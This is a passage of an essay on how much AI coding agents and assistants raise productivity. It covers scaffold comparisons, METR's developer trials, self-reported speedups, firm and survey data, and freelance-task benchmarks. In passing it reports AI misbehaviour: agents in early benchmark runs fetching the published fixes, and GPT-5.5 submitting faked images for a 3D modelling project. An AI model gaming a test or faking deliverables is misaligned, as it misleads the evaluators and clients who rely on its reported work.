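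METR did this for the models at the centre of the late-2025 change. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which extra copies of the model give advice and rate possible actions. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This counts against Thompson's view that changes to the scaffolding made Opus 4.5 suddenly more useful, but doesn't refute it, because METR's agents worked alone, while most people who use Claude Code step in along the way.

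Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding tools and repeated runs to measure chance variation. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, and looked separately at its 45 hardest tasks. On these tasks, the tools' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 percentage points, even though one tool, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Changing the model inside Claude Code had a far larger effect. The small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 or 11 of the 45 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37. Liu and Han kept the agents offline because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the published fix.

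Other comparisons gave similar results. On Agents' Last Exam, a test cited by Liu and Han, scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five tools with the same model and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same tool. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one tool. With the model fixed, the releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) the tool used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in results, the scaffold 0.3%, and the choice of task 32%.

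Scaffolding matters more when a model can handle only a little text at a time. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time, then had the scaffold shorten old results and intervene when work stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and three other models also improved without retuning.

Contrary to Liu and Han, Gundlach and colleagues find in data on 18 models that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. But they adjust for cost, so they mostly measure how much performance a dollar buys. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, which they equate with roughly two years of falling prices. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly reports differences of up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task but only 0 to 8 points in success. In the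 formula, better scaffolding mainly lowers a, the cost of the AI, and reduces the error rate less.

The ideal test would put a 2024 model into a 2026 tool, but none of these studies does that. The closest is METR's April 2025 trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Claude Code, which found no major improvement over METR's own scaffolds. Researchers described the ReAct loop in 2022, so the basic software existed for about three years before agents could do much with it.

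A single release can also bring a smaller gain than the gap between models in Liu and Han's results. In Claude Code, Opus 5 solved an average of 35.3 of the 45 hard tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 36.3, a difference no larger than that between some repeated runs. Several releases together can make a new use possible even if no single release would.

The effects of the model and the tool also can't be fully separated. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the pair did exceptionally well on one test of reproducing scientific results, although they could not show that joint training was the reason. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on records from one tool lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Some of a model's apparent improvement may therefore come from training with its tool, and companies could give existing models more of that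 training under a loose halt.

### Work that is harder to check

A machine can easily catch most errors in software, mathematics and game rebuilding, and the same is true of some office work. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on automatically scored office tasks, and it passed about 88% of those in spreadsheet editing and 74% of those in data analysis. OpenAI says knowledge workers made up about a fifth of Codex's users in June, were growing in number more than three times as fast as developers, and mainly made reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. The gains clearly extend beyond code, though we can't tell from growth in use how many of those contracts were sound.

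A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, but judging whether an argument will persuade a court takes an expert much longer. By April 2026, a public database listed 1,228 court cases involving AI hallucinations, such as citations of cases that don't exist, according to Willison. Many of those errors would have been quick to catch, but a quick check only helps if someone does it. Agents could check citations themselves, as they run tests on code, but they have no equivalent test for whether an argument will persuade a court.

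In medicine, software can check a drug dose against a patient's records, but a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm, and nobody can treat the same patient twice to compare the results. Management decisions are even harder to check, because a reorganisation may take years to show results, and many other things will have changed by then. An agent that plans a reorganisation cannot carry it out, see it fail and try again, and developers cannot easily reward a model for planning one well.

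The MIT study found that failure rates on ordinary job tasks fell slowly, which is another reason not to expect law or management to repeat what happened in software in 2026 as quickly.

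## Why people feel larger gains than experiments measure

The developers who saw coding agents improve suddenly at the end of 2025 were judging from their own experience. In a trial earlier that year, other developers were just as confident that AI had sped up their work, when it had actually slowed them down.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

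Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, most small enough to finish within two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't seem more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.

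The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing all 246 tasks, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning who had read the trial's design forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task was:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

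Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the fractional change in time. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown.

These developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, but they misjudged how AI would change those times.

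### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism about AI, since its use was optional and developers who noticed the slowdown could have stopped. The developers also knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The AI performed poorly on their large, complicated projects and lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down.

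The remaining cause was the AI's unreliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. At that success rate, by the break-even formula, AI saves time only when prompting, waiting and checking together take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. Every developer reported having to modify the accepted code, and 56% of them often made major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the job by hand.

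Another participant, who maintains a browser engine almost alone, did nine tasks with AI and ten without. The agent's tests did not match the style of the project's existing ones, so the maintainer kept correcting them and rewriting the prompt. One large batch took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the forecast hour. The maintainer wrote the code directly on the tasks without AI, but with AI made a kind of game of getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible. This was more fun than typing out similar code but probably no faster.

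Developers may accept slower work if it is easier or more enjoyable. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort, but others noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues neither confirmed nor ruled out this explanation.

METR found evidence against several other explanations for the slowdown. The models were among the best available at the time, and 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed showed only three cases of someone using it anyway. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Developers did not improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one person with more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. A second participant later told METR that they also had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including that person's tasks reduced the speedup to about zero.

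The sample was a small group of experts working on mature projects with strict standards, which is close to the hardest case for AI assistance. Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to join. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

A trial in another field also found that experts gained less. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three design tasks and let a random half of each group use an AI tool. Among those who finished, people with AI took about 20% less time. Product managers accounted for most of that saving, while designers saved no significant time overall and gained only on the most complex task. All four researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, so they had no incentive to find a weak result for designers.

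### Why people misjudge the time AI saves

Experiments on much simpler tasks help explain the error. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three online studies with 2,691 participants in total. The tasks took under five minutes and included adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. In the main study, one group predicted how long the tasks would take and another group did them. A random half of the second group used a chatbot that ran GPT-4o.

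| Average time per task | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual time saving was too small to be statistically significant. People predicted their unaided time well but thought the task would take half as long with AI as it did. They did not expect help in general to save as much, since they predicted that a highly intelligent fellow participant would save them only 11 seconds.

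Most of the missing time was spent writing the prompt, which took 49 seconds, and reading the answer, which took 38. On the easier tasks, people needed 60 seconds alone and 70 with AI. Under the break-even formula, even a perfect model would not be worth using for these tasks, because using and checking the AI takes longer than doing the work by hand. They are therefore not part of the backlog, although a tool that needed no typing might change that.

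People also overestimated how hard it would be to work alone. AI made the tasks feel easier by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but people had expected 0.9. This may be why a method can feel faster even when it takes longer.

Experience with AI made the error worse. In another of the studies, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. They were also less willing to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this within a single session, so the result doesn't show that years of use have the same effect.

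A newer, better model than GPT-4o would not have saved much time on these short tasks, because people would still have had to type the question and read the answer. The results apply less well to long tasks, where a minute of prompting can replace hours of work. Yet the developers in METR's trial also overestimated their gains from AI, on tasks that took about two hours.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

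| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup has grown, mainly because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

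A trial can miss a very large gain if developers don't submit the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI cuts five of them from 2 hours each to 1.8 and the other five from 10 hours each to 2. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a time saving of 10%, although AI would save 68% across all ten.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers another reason to refuse. Some ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they were supposed to do without AI. If developers tended to abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was.

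The refusals show what developers expected, and although their expectations were badly wrong in the first trial, there is some evidence that they were partly right this time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable results in the data, which raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. The saving could be much larger, but only if the missing tasks differ greatly from those that developers submitted, as the 20-hour task suggests some of them do.

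METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, and the two trials support this. If we treat the trials as independent, the improvement is a little over two standard errors for both the returning and the new developers, which is more than chance alone would usually produce. The developers, projects and pay differed between the trials, and people had had more time to learn the tools by the second. But the first trial found no benefit from the first 50 hours of practice, so better tools are a more likely explanation than practice. This evidence is only suggestive, and the trials can't separate the effect of the models from that of the software around them.

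The 19% slowdown comes from experts using early-2025 tools, so it is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The second trial also came before the late-2026 models.

### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

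Both answers could be right. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) explains that AI changes which tasks people choose as well as how long each one takes. Suppose an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), which take five. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour. The engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now produces 4 of each. In METR's example, the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, which gives three measures of the gain:

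| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| Value produced | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 times |
| Speed on the new tasks | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 times |

The gain in value lies between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones. The first is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, and the second is too high because the engineer would never have spent 24 hours on that work without AI. This assumes that people choose their tasks well and know how much time AI saves them, and the Stanford results cast some doubt on that.

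METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The whole week's work would then have taken 3.9 times as long without AI, even if few people visit the site.

The survey's value figures may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also have favoured enthusiasts.

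Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025. Its developers felt 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents overestimated by the same factor in March 2026, the true gain would be about 1.3 times instead of 2. Nobody knows whether they did, so we cannot use self-reports to determine the size of the backlog.

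Speed and value also matter for OpenAI's version of the claim, which relies on the difference in use between heavy and typical users. If heavy users spend much of their extra use on Cadillac tasks, raising everyone else's use to their level would add much less value than that difference suggests.

### From code to finished software

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of self-reports, but the gain depends on which product we count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers added agents that they supervised, and by 180% when they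 also used agents that worked alone. These are the gains from all three kinds of tool together:

| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work needed at each stage. Someone has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide what to release. In their model, if AI multiplies the work arriving at a stage by A and human effort there stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of:

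[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the weight of the arriving work, and σ measures how easily it can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, twice as much code raises the stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This resembles Kremer's O-ring theory, because a plentiful supply of one ingredient cannot make up for a shortage of another.

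The same pattern continues after release. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces studied, with a sharp rise in Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

These measures could also understate the gain. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use. The effects followed the launches of major models, which is further evidence that newer models matter.

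Similar reasoning applies inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR employee giving a personal opinion, estimated the effect on research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their output rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight, under a standard economic model. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because some of the new code is wordy or barely useful. In March, Anthropic's staff had estimated their own gain at a median of four times. AI progress also depends on computing power, and by a formula of Greenblatt's that Kwa cites, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would speed it up by only about 1.7 times.

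### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

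The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't gaming the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in output. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. He and colleagues compared developers within the same months and put the gain at 1.46 times by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

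The gain was also much larger in newer code, with output rising by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company's experience is therefore compatible with METR's first trial, where developers worked on projects about ten years old.

The growth over time could come from practice, which would make it diffusion, or from better models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out during the same months, and the company's records don't show which model each developer used. He and colleagues tried to detect a jump after each release, but their method also found an equally large jump in August 2025, when there was no release. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the gain the company would have had if models had stopped improving in mid-2025.

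Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse and would not show a bug that causes no trouble for a year. Bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests as a whole, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

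Code review changed far more than the quality measures did. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had moved part of its work from using AI as an assistant towards handing tasks over to it. The rate of reversals stayed flat, but that is only weak evidence that the AI's error rate was low enough to justify the change.

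Part of the gain therefore came from changing how the company checked code, which other firms could do with the models they already have. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer similarly advises firms to find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there. If reviewers are already overloaded, a new model that only writes code faster will add little, while one that makes fewer mistakes would also leave them less to check.

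## How large the backlog is once errors are counted

Nobody has measured the backlog directly. OpenAI infers it from the difference between heavy and light users, and Anthropic from the time its models could save. Other researchers test how much paid work AI can complete. The estimates range from very large to modest, depending mostly on how each group treats failures.

### What OpenAI's usage figures measure

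OpenAI counts reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Heavy users used almost three times as many per message, so they also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times the median. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 14% had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search.

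Reasoning tokens measure how much work a model does, which is closer to an input than a benefit. A model can reason for ten minutes and still get the answer wrong, and a podcast producer who needs five attempts to get a usable transcript uses about five times as much reasoning as one who needs only one. In OpenAI's data, Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most reasoning on average. OpenAI notes that people who pay $20 a month in poorer countries may be unusually heavy users, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much each economy gains from AI.

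Users also have different jobs. A programmer with a hard bug needs more reasoning than a receptionist who wants an email reworded, and the receptionist may already be getting all the value AI can offer them. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the 19% who have never used data analysis may have no data to analyse.

OpenAI calls its measure "an imperfect proxy" but thinks it understates the overhang. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose work suits AI would both use it more and save more time, so the survey doesn't show that light users would gain as much by copying heavy users.

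OpenAI would profit from heavier use, as heise online notes. Technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. OpenAI's interest doesn't make its figures wrong, but nobody can convert a sevenfold difference in reasoning into an amount of lost output.

### A productivity forecast that counts failures

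Anthropic's forecast is closer to a measure of the backlog, because it estimates the gain from wide use of existing models. In the first version, Anthropic assumed the models would not improve further and estimated that US labour productivity would rise by an extra 1.8% a year over ten years. Claude read anonymised conversations and estimated how long each task would take a person with and without AI. Anthropic then added up the savings, giving more weight to tasks that account for more of the country's pay. The total includes gains people are already making, so it is larger than the backlog.

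In January, Anthropic (2026) repeated the calculation and multiplied the saving on each task by Claude's success rate. It did this separately for Claude's chat service and its API, which companies use to connect Claude to their own software. It also tested what happens when the tasks that AI speeds up least hold back the rest of a job.

| Added to US productivity growth, percentage points a year | Chat | API |
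|---|---|---|
| Ignoring failures | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Counting failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Counting failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Over ten years, 1.8 points a year would make an hour of work about 20% more productive, and 0.6 points would make it about 6% more productive. Failures alone remove between a third and just under half of the gain. The bottleneck row assumes that workers can't easily replace one task with another. If they could shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain before counting failures would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

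This way of counting failures is probably too lenient. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and ten minutes with AI, and the AI fails a third of the time. Anthropic's adjustment reduces the speedup from 6 times to 3.3 times, or about 18 minutes per task. But if workers always try the AI first and redo the task by hand when it fails, they need 30 minutes on average, a speedup of only 2 times. Errors that nobody catches would reduce the gain further. Anthropic's method would be right if workers used AI only on the parts of a task where it succeeds, but they would have to know in advance which parts those were.

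Claude also judged its own success from the conversations, which rarely show whether a client later rejected the work. People avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail at, so its success rate on those tasks is probably lower.

The choice of tasks changes the forecast more than counting failures does. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would raise the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. The data are from November 2025, and newer models fail less often. The forecast therefore supports the claim that failures remove a large share of the gain better than it supports a specific estimate of the gain.

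### Tasks AI could do and tasks people give it

In a labour market study, Anthropic compared its usage data with 2023 ratings of which work tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated as ones a model could speed up this much, but observed use of Claude covered only 33%. In office and administrative work, 90% of tasks were rated this way. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, had jobs with no measurable use of Claude.

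Part of the gap of 61 percentage points for computer and mathematical work comes from the scoring rather than from a backlog. Anthropic gives a task full weight when Claude does it automatically and half weight when a person works with Claude. If people in these occupations used Claude as an assistant on every task it could speed up, the occupations would still score only 47%. The data also leave out ChatGPT and other companies' models.

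The 2023 ratings concern speed, so a task can score highly even if mistakes make it unsuitable for AI. One of the top-rated tasks is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude for this. A model could speed up the work, but a wrong refill can hurt a patient, someone has to check every refill, and the law limits who may approve them. Anthropic lists model limitations, legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checks as possible reasons for the gap between the ratings and actual use. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes, and wider adoption would close only part of the gap.

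A separate measure in the January report weights each task by how much of the working day it takes and how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers score highly because Claude does well at their main task, although people use Claude for only two of their nine tasks. Microbiologists score lower than a simple count of tasks would suggest, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

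### Code that passes its tests

A success rate also depends on how success is judged. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that Liu and Han used, checks fixes with automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes as if deciding whether to accept them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

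The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some left the bug in place or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

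The AI had only one attempt, while a human programmer would usually revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. But the maintainers normally require tests and ignored their absence here, which favored the AI.

Stricter acceptance can reduce the saving by a larger proportion than it reduces the success rate. For example, the small software fix costs $100 by hand, $5 with an agent and $10 to check. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, using it saves an average of $45 per fix. If only half of those successes are acceptable, the success rate falls to 30% and the saving falls by two-thirds, to $15, because the firm still pays for the agent and the check every time. The firm recovers much of the saving if a short comment from the reviewer is enough for the agent to repair the fix.

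### Single work products and whole projects

GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on about 70% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of specialised work products, but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the index to measure whether AI can do whole freelance jobs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, and human graders compare each result with a paid professional's version.

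The projects include architectural design, 3D modelling, animation, audio production and data analysis. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and that the graders ask whether a reasonable client would accept the result. A GDPval task requires one product from clear instructions, while a freelance project can require several files that have to work together.

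This difference alone could produce a gap of that size. If every project had ten parts and AI had an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it would complete only 2.8% of projects. But Xinzhiyuan reports that longer projects in the index were not consistently harder for AI, so the number of parts can't be the whole explanation. The kind of work probably matters at least as much, because many of the projects require professional design software and good visual judgment.

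The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the index's projects in July 2026, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out in October 2025. Some of the rise may come from better scaffolding, which now includes a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, and GPT-5.2's GDPval score is nearly a year old, so current models probably do better on both tests.

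We can use these success rates to estimate whether it is worth trying AI on a project first. The average project is worth $600. If the projects a model completes are worth that much on average, a model that succeeds 15.8% of the time saves about $95 per attempt before costs.

| Model | Projects completed | Average saving per attempt before costs | Most the model could spend per project |
|---|---|---|---|
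| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

At the full budget, none of the three models would save money, even if checking were free. They may have spent less than the limit, and a client could choose the types of project where they do best, but checking this kind of work is expensive. GPT-5.5 submitted faked images for one 3D modelling project, and a checker could detect this only by opening the 3D model. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders instead of people, the graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

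These calculations treat a failed project as worthless, although some failures are nearly finished. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% but earns an average score of 77.4%. If every pass earned full marks, the failed tasks would average about 58%. A client who wanted to hand off these tasks would reject more than half of the results. A professional who could finish the incomplete ones quickly might still save a lot of time.

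Epoch AI found something similar when it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

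Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could take over whole professions, because their tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The tests therefore suggest that the backlog available through hand-off is much smaller than the GDPval score implies. They are weaker evidence about assistance, which needs a lower success rate and can use unfinished work.

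### Unused value that better adoption can release

The clearest evidence for a backlog comes from customer support. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its support staff an AI assistant built on a language model from before ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies, which staff could use, change or ignore. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026) reports that AI assistance in such work increased the number of queries resolved per hour by 14%, with the largest gains among less experienced staff.

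The early model made far more mistakes than current ones, but the company didn't need a low error rate because checking took little extra time. Employees were already talking to the customer and could read a suggestion in seconds. Before the company introduced the assistant, that 14% gain was part of the backlog, as was the same gain at any similar company that could have bought the tool but hadn't.

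Some of that gain is now being used. Anthropic's labour market study ranks customer service representatives as the second most exposed occupation, and their main tasks appear increasingly often in the software that companies connect to Claude. But many firms still use AI very little. The Productivity Institute reports that 89% of organisations use it somewhere, but most workers use it for no more than one or two hours a week. Only a quarter of organisations have changed how they work to make better use of it.

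The institute estimates that closing the gap between what AI could do for British businesses and what it delivers would add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This is close to Anthropic's lowest estimates for the United States, but the two use different methods, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Bytes Technology Group, which commissioned the research, is a technology company with an interest in persuading businesses that they are underusing AI.

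The customer-support result is stronger evidence of unused value than light use is, because the same kind of worker resolved more queries in the same job after getting the tool.

### Two surveys that fit both explanations

The US National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% of the executives saw no measurable effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years (Gao 2026, *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*). Two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter never used it.

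Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and the 37% who had done so in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working on average. About half of these recent users saved almost no time, while a few saved more than 20% and some took longer.

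Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the time saved was 1.4%. An executive could easily miss a change that small, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. The time workers saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with the increase in their output. They mostly used the saved time to work more slowly or take longer breaks. Workers estimated both the time saved and the increase in output themselves, and people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

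The average saving of 3.8% reported in the survey is compatible with very different backlogs. Suppose AI is reliable enough to help with only 10% of each user's work, where it saves 38% of the time. If users applied it to all of that work, they would save 3.8% overall and there would be no backlog. Now suppose AI could save the same share of time on 50% of their work, but they use it on only a fifth of that. They would still save 3.8% overall, when they could save 19%.

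Other details in the Korean data also have two possible explanations. A typical user got about 70% of their time saving from a single task. Perhaps AI was reliable enough only for that task, or the user had never tried it on the others. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and about 40% of those blamed their own unfamiliarity with AI, which practice could fix. Suh and Oh think some tasks may have taken longer because of the time spent on prompts, checks and coordination, a problem that practice might not fix.

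Evidence from later in 2026 is just as ambiguous. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that individual employees describe gains to their companies, but the companies see few results across the whole business. One personnel executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had got for it. Poor management could explain this, but so could employees spending the time they save on drafts correcting the AI's errors.

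### Skilled newcomers and electric motors

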